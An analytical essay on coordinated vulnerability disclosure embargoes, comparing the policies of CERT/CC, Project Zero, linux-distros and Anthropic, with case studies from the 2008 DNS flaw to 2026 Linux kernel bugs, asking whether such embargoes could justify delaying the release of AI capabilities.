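# Software vulnerability embargoes as a model for delaying AI capabilities

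## What is a disclosure embargo, and how does one run?

A disclosure embargo is an agreement to keep a newly found software security flaw secret for a limited time, so that the people responsible for the software can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. The finder reports the flaw privately, waits, and publishes the details later, either by agreement or on a fixed date. Security specialists call this procedure coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Participants know that some secrets will leak and that someone else may find the same flaw independently (rediscovery), but they think a few weeks of imperfect secrecy are still worthwhile.

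In 2026 the AI company Anthropic took a similar approach to releasing a whole AI model. It gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting such flaws, so that defenders could use it first. Whether the reasoning behind embargoes also justifies such delays depends on why embargoes work for software, to the extent that they do.

### One flaw from discovery to installation

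Suppose a researcher, Ana, is testing an open-source library that other programs use to open image files. Web servers, phones and hospital scanners all contain it. She notices that an image with a false width in its header makes the library write data into memory that belongs to something else. This is a vulnerability, a mistake in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow. After a few days' work, Ana has an exploit (a working method of attack) in the form of an image file that takes over any machine that opens it. Every machine with the library has been exposed since a programmer wrote the faulty line, but only to someone who knows of the mistake, and as far as anyone can tell, only Ana does. No patch (a change to the code that removes the flaw) exists yet, which makes the flaw a zero-day.

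The embargo begins when Ana sends a private report to the library's maintainers, the developers who look after the project. For a commercial product, she would write to the vendor. She sets a disclosure deadline, here 90 days, after which she will publish whether or not a patch exists. Perhaps five people now know about the flaw, and users are as exposed as before. If nobody answered, Ana could turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an organisation at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and vendors. CERT/CC staff would check the report, try to reach the vendor themselves, and begin planning for publication 45 days after the first attempt at contact, as described in CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

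The maintainers reproduce the fault, write a patch and test it. By day 50 the patch is ready, but they keep it out of the project's public code repository, where anyone could read it and work out what it repairs.

Most people get the library as part of a larger product, such as Debian, Ubuntu or another Linux distribution. So Ana now writes to linux-distros, a private mailing list that reaches security contacts at twenty distributions. Openwall, the project that runs the list, publishes its rules in *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. Ana must propose a publication date no more than 14 days away, and she chooses day 57. Recipients may use her report only to get the flaw fixed for their own users, and they may not hint at it to colleagues who aren't involved in that work. They also may not ship the fix before the publication date, even without explanation, because a customer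 could examine it and find the flaw. Dozens of people now know about the flaw, so a leak is more likely than at any earlier point, though ordinary users are no safer yet.

Some finders skip this step for that reason. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, does not share its reports with third parties by default. Project Zero (2019) says it has seen sharing lead to problems including leaks, slower patch releases and inconsistent rules about whom to include.

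On day 57 the maintainers release the patch, the distributions send out updated packages, and Ana posts a description to a public list, with enough detail for outsiders to repair their own copies. She may hold back the exploit for up to 30 days, and Openwall suggests that she match the delay to her estimate of how long others would need to write one. The flaw is now an n-day, meaning that its patch or details are public but many systems still have it. Machines that update that morning are safe from it, but the rest are in more danger than they were on day 56, because attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves.

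Each user stays exposed until their own machine is updated. A web server with automatic updates may be safe within hours, but a phone can't be updated until its manufacturer releases the patch, and a hospital scanner may go unpatched for years. If there had been no patch by day 90, Ana would have published anyway, and users would have had to protect themselves in other ways, such as switching off image previews.

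### Secrecy, full disclosure and the compromise

Ana's conduct follows one of three policies that security researchers have argued over for decades. Under another, permanent secrecy, she would have told only the maintainers, or nobody, and never published. The argument for secrecy is that finding a flaw is hard work, and publishing it does that work for attackers. Project Zero concedes that a vendor can fix a flaw without urgency if only the vendor and the reporter know of it, but objects that attackers keep finding or buying the same flaws. It also argues that attackers study patches closely and soon recover the details, while defenders rarely have the resources to analyze them as deeply, so silence after a fix mostly keeps defenders ignorant.

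Under full disclosure, Ana would have published everything on the day she found the flaw, so that users could take precautions at once and the vendor would be under pressure to fix it quickly. Supporters of this policy argue that attackers may already know of the flaw. In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers posted flaws openly, that it would start publishing every flaw 45 days after receiving the report. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, complained to Government Technology that withholding a flaw for 45 days helps the "bad guys", who do not need that long. Google (2015) defended deadlines on related grounds, arguing that attackers invest considerably more in finding flaws than defenders do. In Google's judgement, advanced attackers therefore often already know of a flaw that its researchers find in a prominent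 target. If so, a long embargo mostly hides flaws from users, but if not, full disclosure endangers many people whom nobody was about to attack.

Under coordinated disclosure, the policy Ana followed, a flaw is disclosed privately first and publicly later. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that when no responsible route to publication exists, people who discover flaws often feel they have no choice but to publish on their own to force the vendor to act. A coordinator who promises publication on a known date gives them a reason to wait. But CERT/CC also thinks that announcing a flaw gratuitously, with no evidence that anyone is exploiting it, may not serve public safety.

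In the older form of coordinated disclosure, the vendor chose the disclosure date. Google's researchers worked that way for more than a decade, but Project Zero reports that many fixes took over six months, so the team moved to deadlines. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) instead leaves timelines open-ended by default, because OpenAI expected AI systems to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which maintainers might need longer to deal with.

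One drawback of a deadline is that the finder sometimes publishes a flaw that nobody has fixed. Project Zero has long argued that this does little harm. Its reports usually describe one of several flaws that a real attack must combine, and an attacker skilled enough to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. This argument assumes that exploits are hard to write, which is less true than it used to be.

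### How long the standard windows are

Two of the best-known disclosure windows changed in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after the report, fixed or not, and would cut that period in two stages. Three days later, Anthropic shortened its own windows in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Reports Anthropic makes before 1 January 2027 keep the terms of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026).

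| Body | Time before publication | Details held back after a patch | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days from the report, patch or no patch | No set period | Usually sooner |
| Project Zero, per Silvanovich | 90 days from the report, patch or no patch; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | None (30 days until November 2026) | Google's general policy (7 days as of 2025) |
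| linux-distros, per Openwall | 14 days at most from the message to the list; under 7 preferred | Exploit code only, up to 30 days | No separate figure |
| Anthropic, reports before 1 January 2027 | 90 days, or the release of a patch if sooner | 45 days | 7 days for critical flaws |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 30 days | 7 days |

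Much of the variation in embargo length comes from how much work remains when the embargo begins. A vendor that hears from Project Zero gets a detailed description of the flaw and often a suggested patch, but it must still confirm the flaw, decide on a correct fix, test it and ship it. The members of linux-distros usually receive a flaw that already has a fix, so they only have to build and test packages.

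The number of participants also matters. In a 2012 exchange on the list's maximum embargo, Marc Deslauriers of Ubuntu objected that a week was short for preparing and testing updates. The list's founder, Solar Designer (2012), replied in *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format* that distributions that are ready should not have to hold back a fix while others catch up, and that each extra day is another chance for a leak, a rediscovery or an accidental early release. Both arguments have merit. Even after speeding up its ordinary kernel updates in 2026, Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, runs them on a two-week cycle, which is as long as the list's maximum embargo, according to its *Accelerating delivery of CVE fixes with a new Kernel release strategy*. Openwall partly resolves the disagreement by requiring member distributions to have a record of releasing fixes within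 10 days of publication, because the users of a slower one would gain little from a week's notice.

Disclosure windows also reflect a guess about how soon someone else will find the flaw, and this guess is what changed in 2026. Anthropic writes that the older norms were based on the assumptions that rediscovery was unlikely and that fixes moved at human speed. It no longer believes either, because a bug that one AI model can find is increasingly within reach of another. It reports a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no figure in the announcement. Silvanovich gives the same reason and adds that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one.

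CERT/CC, by contrast, still calls 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. The researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, predicted that maintainers would "burn out and give up" under shorter deadlines. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers and might make some firms stop trying to meet the deadline, so the team is phasing the change in.

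Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Anthropic gives the most severe flaws the shortest window. Silvanovich of Project Zero argues that severity should not affect timing, because it does not affect whether attackers will find a flaw. That is true, but severity does affect the expected harm, which is the likelihood that attackers find the flaw multiplied by the damage it would do. A maintainer who cannot fix everything in 30 days therefore has good reason to start with the flaws that would do the most damage.

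CERT/CC, Anthropic and Project Zero allow more time for some hard cases, while Openwall asks reporters not to request an embargo longer than its 14-day limit. Fixing a flaw in a technical standard or processor may require many companies to change their products together. Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in common processors, stayed under embargo for 216 days. This was one of 10 extensions that Project Zero counted among 2,103 cases up to July 2025.

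### Two delays under one word

People use "embargo" for both the time it takes to make a patch and the time it takes to install it. Project Zero's previous rule, introduced in Willis (2021), separated the two. Vendors had 90 days to produce a fix, and Project Zero withheld the technical details for 30 days after the fix so that users could install it. In the examples in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77, and one patched on day 83 became public on day 113.

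Secrecy gives much less protection in the second wait. Once the patch is out, an attacker can compare the old version with the new one instead of searching the entire program for a mistake, so only the explanation of the flaw was secret during those 30 days. Project Zero considers a public source-code patch usually equivalent to disclosure, and Openwall, with narrow exceptions, treats a flaw as public once its fix is in an open repository.

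Silvanovich has now dropped the 30 days as "no longer meaningful", because AI models let attackers turn a patch into an exploit almost at once, and because the silence could give users a false sense of safety. Anthropic keeps its own 30-day delay to give users time to install the fix. The value of the delay depends mainly on how much a written explanation would help an attacker who already has the patch. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst with more than ten years' experience, used a language model to help build a working exploit from security patches for the web framework React in half an hour. The explanation would add little for someone like him, but it might still help a less skilled attacker.

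The second wait also includes an earlier stretch that users never see. In 2025 Willis described an "upstream patch gap", the period in which, say, a chip maker has a fix ready but the phone makers that use the chip have not yet built it into their own updates. Project Zero responded with a trial in which it announced the vendor, the product and the deadline about a week after each report, without technical details. Phone makers could then ask the chip maker what was coming. The linux-distros list addresses the same gap by letting redistributors do some of their work during the secret period, so that packages are ready on the day of publication. No embargo can also cover the last step, in which millions of owners install the update.

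### When a temporary secret helps

Anand lists four assumptions behind a 90-day window: probably no one else has found the flaw, anyone else who finds it will take a while, the vendor has a comfortable head start, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. He thinks all four no longer hold. Silvanovich accepts much of this but still judges that delay benefits users in the short term. In April 2026 the maintainer Jeremy Stanley told other open-source developers that he was tempted to treat any flaw that a researcher finds with a language model as trivially discoverable, and to stop embargoing such flaws. Dahlman (2026) answered in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that it depends on what the discovery cost, and that finding a flaw with a small model on a home computer is different from a laboratory spending tens of thousands of dollars on computation to find one.

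A temporary secret helps defenders more than attackers only if attackers don't already have it and are slow to find it, the people who share it keep it, and defenders have specific work to do in the meantime that leaves exposed users safer. For a software flaw, that work is a patch. What would it be for an AI capability, and how many other developers could build the same capability while defenders were doing it?

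## Do fixed deadlines make vendors fix flaws sooner?

An embargo protects users only if the vendor spends the time making a patch, and vendors often have reasons to put that off. A fix takes engineers away from features that customers will pay for, and a hasty update can break customers' machines. If attackers use the flaw in the meantime, the people who run the software bear most of the loss. The vendor's reputation may suffer too, but only once an attack comes to light. Until then customers can't tell a slow vendor from a fast one, so the slow one loses few sales. An open-ended promise of secrecy makes this worse, because it removes the publicity that might embarrass the vendor into acting.

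A publication date makes the vendor bear some of the consequences of delay, because from that day customers can ask why there is no patch. The vendor can avoid the question by shipping one in time. This works only if the vendor believes that the finder will publish. Publishing an unfixed flaw is unpleasant for everyone, so a vendor may bet that the finder will give way. If the finder extends the date for anyone who asks, vendors have little reason to take it seriously. This is why Google's Project Zero has been so rigid. In January 2020 Willis wrote that the team wanted to apply its deadlines "without fear or favour", and by then it had made two exceptions in five years.

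### Evidence from the early 2000s

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that catalogued known flaws, to estimate how disclosure changed the time a vendor took to release a patch. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster than mild ones, and open-source developers patched faster than makers of closed software. A revised version came out as *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010).

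Analysts usually study data like these with survival analysis. They estimate the chance that a flaw still unpatched on a given day will be patched next, and look for what raises or lowers that chance. Read this way, "137% more likely" means that the chance of a patch on any given day was about 2.4 times as high once the flaw was public.

This effect is large, but it comes from disclosure itself rather than from a deadline. Instant disclosure gets users a patch a month sooner, but it also tells attackers about the flaw on the first day. A deadline is meant to get some of the speed without the exposure, and it relies on vendors reacting to the prospect of publicity as well as to publicity itself. The study includes some indirect evidence on this. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC was not handling. Arora and colleagues attribute this to CERT/CC's good contacts with vendors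 and the value of its analysis, but its 45-day deadline may also explain part of the difference.

Another difficulty is that finders do not choose at random which flaws to publish. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, reanalysed the researchers' published data for 2001 to 2003. On a simple plot, public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than privately reported ones, the opposite of what the incentive argument implies. The blogger suspected that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity in a model, he concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer than patches for public ones.

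That conclusion looks backwards. In the type of model he used, a positive coefficient means an earlier patch. Private reporting has a positive coefficient on average in his results. Severe flaws and open-source vendors do too, which matches what Arora and colleagues found. His model fits the data poorly, so it is weak evidence against the original study, but it does suggest that the answer depends on how the analyst handles severity.

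### Project Zero's changing rules

More recent evidence comes from Project Zero's published figures on how vendors responded to its deadlines. Before the team existed, Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date, and Project Zero says some of their reports never led to a fix. When the team started in 2014, it set a 90-day limit and published each flaw at the deadline or when the vendor fixed it, whichever came first.

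The first change came in February 2015, after a dispute with Microsoft, which releases most of its patches once a month. Grooten (2015), in *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism*, described the problem as a vendor having a patch but still testing it or waiting for its regular release day. To address this, Google added a 14-day grace period, but only for vendors that had named a release date within it. Google also moved deadlines that fell on weekends or US public holidays to the next working day. A vendor that was not close to having a patch gained no time from the grace period and at most a few days from the weekend and holiday rule.

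In January 2020 the team switched to publishing on day 90 even if the fix came earlier. Under the old rule, if a vendor fixed a flaw on day 20, the team could publish the details immediately, when few users had updated. The new rule gave users 70 days to install that patch. Willis hoped this would reward vendors for fixing flaws quickly. He also wanted them to use any spare time to look for a flaw's root cause and for similar mistakes nearby. Some vendors had complained that they couldn't predict when a researcher would consider a flaw fixed, but this mattered less once the publication date no longer depended on it.

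A year later Willis reported that the team had not seen a significant shift in how long vendors took to develop patches. Vendors still worried that details would be published before most users had updated, and he concluded that they had not clearly understood how the 90 days were meant to be split between making a patch and installing it. The 2021 rule, called 90+30, therefore set separate periods of 90 days for making the patch and 30 for installing it. Willis called this a slight regression, because outside defenders would wait longer for details that help them test a patch or detect an attack. He planned to compensate by shortening both periods and thought they would likely be 84 and 28 days in 2022, but they were still 90 and 30 in July 2025.

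That month the team began its trial of announcing each report within about a week. Willis said the notices would not help attackers, since they carry no technical details and everyone already knows that complex software has flaws. He conceded they would bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose software nobody else redistributes. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure but thought notices that don't indicate severity could cause needless panic. He also noted that Google gains when its competitors' products look unsafe. The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws in Apple software that the team had reported four days earlier.

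Ten days later, Project Zero went back to its 2020 design, in which the publication date does not depend on when the flaw is fixed. It also dropped the grace period and began cutting the disclosure period towards 30 days. AI was the main reason, but Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) also describes an older problem. The team and a vendor often went back and forth several times over whether a flaw was fixed, especially when the code was not public. Vendors are now trying remedies other than patches, such as temporarily switching off part of a program, and Project Zero expects these to make it even harder to tell whether a flaw is fixed.

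### What happened to fix times

Google's first figures, from February 2015, covered 154 flaws that vendors had fixed, 85% of them within 90 days. Of the 73 fixed flaws that Google had reported after 1 October 2014, 95% were fixed within 90 days. The second figure overstates how quickly vendors fixed flaws, because only about four and a half months had passed since that date. For example, a flaw reported on 1 December could be counted only if its vendor had fixed it within about 75 days.

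Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, published a fuller analysis of flaws reported from 2019 to 2021, and the team updated its totals in July 2025.

| Flaws counted | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed in the grace period | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154 fixed by February 2015, per Google | 85% | No grace period yet | 15% |
| 346 reported from 2019 to 2021 and since fixed, per Schoen | 85% | 10% | 5% |
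| 1,927 from February 2015 to July 2025, per Project Zero | 85% | 12% | 3% |

The share of flaws fixed within 90 days has hardly changed in a decade. Project Zero reports 96.9% for the last row because it counts fixes made in the grace period as on time. From its founding to July 2025, the team published 95 of 2,131 flaws before users had a patch.

Schoen reports that the average time to fix fell from about 80 days three years before 2021 to 67 days for flaws reported in 2019, 54 for 2020 and 52 for 2021. Very late fixes also became rarer. One flaw overran both the deadline and the grace period in 2021, compared with an average of nine in each of the previous two years. The figures from July 2025 cover only the share of flaws fixed on time, not the average time to fix.

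### How much of this was the deadline?

The best sign that the deadline itself matters is how quickly vendors fixed the flaws that missed it. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors failed to fix 298 flaws by day 90, and they fixed 238 of those (80%) in the next 14 days. If vendors had ignored the deadline, more of these late fixes would probably have arrived over the following months. Some would have come soon anyway, since Microsoft took 83 days on average and releases patches monthly. Still, 80% is a lot for two weeks, and a general improvement in engineering would not make fixes cluster just after day 90. The clustering doesn't show how long the same vendors would have taken without a deadline.

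Showing that deadlines make vendors fix flaws sooner requires a comparison, and Project Zero has no group of similar flaws that it reported without a deadline. It can only look back to the years when vendors chose the date and many fixes took more than six months. The team also says that one vendor, which it doesn't name, responded 40% faster to reports about the same product over seven years, and that another unnamed vendor doubled the regularity of its security updates in response to the policy. The 40% figure covers a single product, so it at least can't be the result of researchers moving on to faster vendors.

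Changes in what the researchers study make the average hard to interpret. Apple received 61 of the reports counted for 2019 but only 11 for 2021. If the mix of vendors had stayed as it was in 2019, the averages would have been about 67 days in 2019, 58 in 2020 and 53 in 2021, so the shift between the large vendors explains little of the overall fall. But roughly two-thirds of the remaining improvement comes from Schoen's "others", a group of more than thirty smaller vendors and projects whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. Schoen warns that this drop may reflect different research targets rather than faster work. Microsoft and Apple improved modestly, from 85 days to 76 and from 71 to 64 respectively.

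Vendors were also changing how they release software, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with Project Zero. With open-source browsers, anyone can see when a fix enters the public code. Schoen found that their developers took 8.8 days on average to get from a report to a public fix and another 37.3 days to release a version containing it, so much of the time to fix was spent waiting for a release. Chrome took 30 days in all, which Schoen credits partly to its rapid release cycle. Google was then shortening that cycle from six weeks to four. Deadlines give vendors a reason to release more often, but so does wanting to ship new features sooner.

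Even an accurate estimate of how deadlines affect Project Zero's reports might not apply to other researchers' reports. Schoen notes that vendors may act faster on Project Zero's reports both because they trust the team and because it will publish. An unknown researcher who sets the same 90-day deadline but sends a vague report with no suggested patch should expect a slower response.

I think the evidence favours the view that deadlines make vendors fix flaws sooner. Vendors respond to publicity, and they visibly work to Project Zero's deadline. But none of the evidence gives a trustworthy estimate of how many days deadlines save.

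### The costs of holding vendors to a date

A vendor in a hurry may block the particular attack in the report without fixing the underlying mistake, and attackers can then get around the patch with a small change. Willis acknowledged in 2020 that pressure for speed could make this worse, and letting vendors use the full 90 days without losing time for installation was partly meant to address it. Project Zero also reviews patches, and says that on several occasions the first one was incomplete or introduced a new flaw. If a fix is incomplete, under the 2020 policy Project Zero adds the new details to the existing report, which may already be public, and the vendor gets no new deadline. That gives vendors a strong reason to be thorough the first time, but it leaves users exposed when they aren't.

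Deadlines can also push vendors to work on the wrong flaws. Companies that Project Zero consulted in 2026 warned that a harsh limit could make them fix the flaws it reports ahead of more severe ones reported by others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. The team had already acknowledged that some vendors do this. It argues that if more researchers set deadlines, vendors will have to rank flaws by their overall impact again. That may be right, but until it happens, vendors achieve some of the speed in Project Zero's figures by delaying fixes for flaws that the figures leave out.

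Volunteer maintainers have the least spare time to meet shorter deadlines. Silvanovich responded to the warning that such deadlines would burn maintainers out by saying that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026 in under 30 days, except for one that took 31. This is good evidence that volunteers can meet the new limit for Project Zero's reports, but weaker evidence that they can meet it for everyone's. ITPro cites a count by the security firm VulnCheck of 100,000 flaws discovered so far in 2026, more than double the total for 2025, and a maintainer who meets one finder's deadline may be falling behind on many others.

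The most serious drawback of fixed deadlines is that a finder sometimes has to carry out the threat to publish. In *Google says it will be (a little) less evil over vulnerability disclosure*, Cluley asked in 2015 why pressuring a vendor required publishing code that shows how to exploit an unfixed flaw. Project Zero replies that one report is rarely enough for an attack, and that defenders use the sample code to test their protections and decide what to patch first. It adds that a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline, and that an attacker who uses a published flaw runs a growing risk of detection.

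Project Zero's defence also depends on such cases being rare. The team argues that publishing a handful of unfixed flaws does little for attackers, while the deadline makes vendors fix all the others sooner. With a 90-day deadline plus a grace period, 3% of reported flaws were published unfixed. A 30-day deadline with no grace period is much harder to meet, since Apple took an average of 64 days to fix a flaw in 2021 and Microsoft took 76. Unless the large vendors have become far faster since then, or do so before January 2028, Project Zero will have to publish many more unfixed flaws, while AI models are making it easier to turn a description into an attack.

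## What happens when an embargo breaks early?

Sometimes the details of a flaw come out before the planned date, while vendors are still preparing, and defenders lose time they were counting on. This can happen in three ways: an insider who agreed to keep the secret leaks it, an outsider infers the flaw from the fix or from visible work on one, or someone else finds the same flaw independently.

Telling fewer people about a flaw makes a leak less likely, but it doesn't stop outsiders from inferring the flaw from its fix or discovering it independently. Inference depends on how much of the fix they can see and how clearly it reveals the mistake. Independent discovery depends on how hard the flaw is to find and how many capable people are looking, neither of which the embargo's participants control.

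### The DNS flaw of 2008

Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to turn a web address into the number of the machine to contact. An attacker could use the flaw to plant false answers in a DNS server, sending that server's users to a malicious site or diverting their email. Many vendors' products shared the weakness, so if one vendor had released a patch alone, it would have put the other vendors' customers at risk.

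Kaminsky contacted CERT/CC on 19 March, and engineers from the main vendors met at Microsoft on 31 March. He told only key security vendors and government overseers, according to VentureBeat. On 8 July, after almost four months of secrecy, he and more than 80 vendors announced the flaw and released patches together.

Kaminsky then tried to keep the details secret for a second period by asking other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days, as MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* recounts. He planned to explain everything at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August. He had some reason to hope the secret would hold, because the patch did not directly reveal the flaw he had found. It made DNS servers' requests harder to predict, a general defence that others had recommended for years.

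This disguise did not last long. Claburn (2008) reports in *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* that another researcher, Pieter de Boer, found the flaw 51 hours after the announcement. The public did not hear about that until the conference. But on 21 July, the 13th day, the researcher Halvar Flake posted his guess about the flaw on his blog. Staff at Matasano, a security firm that already knew the details, then published a post confirming it. Matasano took the post down and apologised the same day, but eWeek noted that readers could still find it through Google.

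Both inference and an insider's leak played a part here. Flake's post was speculation until Matasano confirmed it. In *Details of the DNS flaw revealed*, Edge (2008) blamed the whole affair on the attempt to contain the information. Asking security researchers not to guess probably did encourage some of them to try. Still, de Boer needed only two days, so the details might well have been public by the second week of July without the request.

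Kaminsky's counts give an idea of how much the extra days helped. Visitors to his website could test whether their DNS server had the patch. On 8 and 9 July, 85% of the servers tested were vulnerable, and by 25 July just over 50% were. At the conference he said that 70% of Fortune 500 companies had patched, 15% had tried but had trouble with other network equipment, and 15% had done nothing.

If the later visitors resembled the earlier ones, about two-fifths of the vulnerable servers got the patch in just over two weeks. But people who test their servers are probably more careful than average. The second count also came four days after the leak. By then US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, was urging everyone to patch immediately, and Kaminsky was telling administrators to stay late and do it that day, so some of the improvement came from the embargo breaking.

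Attackers used the flaw. In late July, someone altered an AT&T server so that people trying to reach Google got a page of advertisements. Kaminsky suspected that there had been far more incidents and that the victims had kept quiet about them.

Claburn thought de Boer's quick find made Kaminsky's secrecy look wiser. That is true of the months before 8 July, when vendors used the time to build patches for everyone. After the patches came out, the secret lasted nearly two weeks partly because de Boer said nothing, and an equally skilled attacker could have targeted most of the world's DNS servers. In *Black Ops 2008*, Kaminsky (2008) claimed that the effort had protected hundreds of millions of users, but conceded that the idea of a patch nobody could reverse engineer was "officially discredited".

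### Heartbleed, 2014

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. In March 2014 Neel Mehta of Google found a bug that let an outsider make a server running OpenSSL send back pieces of its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The bug had been in released versions for two years. Google's engineers had a patch by 21 March and began protecting Google's own servers. On 1 April Google told the OpenSSL developers, who planned to publish a fix on 9 April.

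On 2 April Codenomicon, a Finnish company that tests software for security flaws, found the same mistake without knowing about Google's discovery. The company reported the mistake to Finland's national cyber security centre, which contacted OpenSSL on 7 April. The OpenSSL developers decided that two discoveries so close together made it more dangerous to leave the flaw unpatched. They released the fix that day, although nobody had leaked anything and no details were public.

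It is odd that two teams found the mistake within about two weeks of each other after it had gone unnoticed for two years. The timing may have been chance, but other serious flaws in encryption software had come to light that February and March, and they may have prompted several teams to look at similar code. If so, the two discoveries were independent only in the sense that neither team told the other. Anyone who finds a flaw by following a trend or using a new tool should expect others to find it too.

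The delay had helped only a few organisations by then. Google was safe, and so were Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver web pages for many other companies and had heard early. Red Hat learned of the flaw only on the evening of 6 April. Other Linux distributions had at most a few hours' notice that something was coming, so most built their fixed packages after attackers could read the announcement. Canada's tax agency said someone had used the flaw to steal about 900 taxpayers' social insurance numbers from its systems.

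The distributions might have used the two lost days to prepare, but the earlier days hadn't helped them because nobody had told them about the vulnerability. The OpenSSL developers had told only a few people, to prevent a leak. When the embargo ended for a different reason, almost everyone else had to start preparing from scratch.

### Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18

The processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre let one program read memory belonging to another. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the first of these flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Nobody could replace all the affected processors, so the makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services had to work around the flaws in software. They agreed to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018.

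In the meantime, researchers at Graz University of Technology and at the German company Cyberus Technology also found Meltdown, each independently, and Paul Kocher, who was working with a group of academics, independently found Spectre. All of them reported privately and joined the embargo, so their discoveries increased the number of people who knew about the flaws without breaking the embargo.

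Work on the fix gave the secret away, because Linux developers do most of their work in public. Late in 2017 they rushed through a large change to how the kernel, the core of the operating system, separates its own memory from that of other programs. The change slowed some computers, and outsiders wondered why developers who normally argue about such slowdowns for months were accepting this one in weeks. On 26 December an AMD engineer publicly asked for AMD's processors to be exempted because they were not vulnerable to the attacks that the change guarded against. By 2 January the technology news site The Register was reporting a design flaw in Intel's chips. On 3 January an outside researcher announced that he had reproduced an attack, and the companies published that day. Google said it published early because press reports and speculation had raised the risk of exploitation.

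The embargo had lasted 216 of its planned 222 days, and many fixes were ready. Apple had shipped some protection in December. Linux had merged its main defence against Meltdown, Microsoft released an update on the day of publication, and the largest cloud companies had already protected most of their machines. But Ubuntu's users had to wait until 9 January for patched kernels, because Canonical had been working towards the agreed date.

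Seven months under embargo were not enough to produce reliable fixes for Spectre. On 22 January Intel told customers to stop installing some of its processor updates because they were making computers restart unexpectedly. Keeping the embargo for another six days would probably not have prevented this. Nobody had told the developers of the operating system OpenBSD about Spectre, so they began work only when it became public.

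### Copy Fail, when the distributions never heard

In spring 2026 Linux had two serious flaws in quick succession. Both let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found the first, Copy Fail. The finders reported it to the kernel security team on 23 March, and developers committed a fix on 1 April, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*. The finders published the flaw and a working exploit on 29 April.

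By then the fix had been in the public code for 28 days, but no distribution had shipped it. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, recorded this on 30 April in *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026). AlmaLinux, a free distribution that closely follows Red Hat's, had patched kernels in general release on the evening of 1 May (Wright, *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) Patches Released*, 2026). On the same day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

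Nobody broke an embargo in the copyfail case. The finders never reported the flaw to linux-distros, the distributions' private mailing list, and Techzine judged that this omission made attacks much more likely. The finders said they had given the kernel security team a fully working exploit and only later learned that such details do not automatically reach the distributions. James (2026), in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, quoted this statement as proof that the team knew how serious the flaw was.

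The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that the team would not have told anyone anyway. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) described the team's job as getting a flaw fixed and merged as quickly as possible, after which its role is over. He did not remember whether this report had come with an exploit, because the team had handled hundreds of others since then. Three days later he added that he did not want people who report flaws to contact linux-distros at all, because it caused more problems than it was worth.

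His approach relies on a fix going unnoticed among thousands of other changes until users receive it in an ordinary update. It works reasonably well for distributions that take every stable kernel release. Many large distributions instead pick out individual fixes, so they need to know which ones matter. They did not know that the Copy Fail fix mattered, so the four weeks of near-secrecy that kept most attackers from learning about the flaw also kept most defenders from acting on it.

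### Dirty Frag, when the fix was public first

Copy Fail prompted another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, to look for similar mistakes. He found two that an attacker could combine and called the combination Dirty Frag. In *Dirty Frag*, Laovakul and Pawanawiwat reconstructed the disclosure from Kim's account and from netdev, the public mailing list where developers review changes to Linux networking code.

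| Date in 2026 | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Kim reports one flaw to the kernel security team | He posts a patch for it to netdev |
| 30 April | Kim reports the other flaw, and nine hours later Kuan-Ting Chen independently reports the same one | Kim posts a patch for it to netdev |
| 4 May | | Chen posts the version of the fix that developers later adopt |
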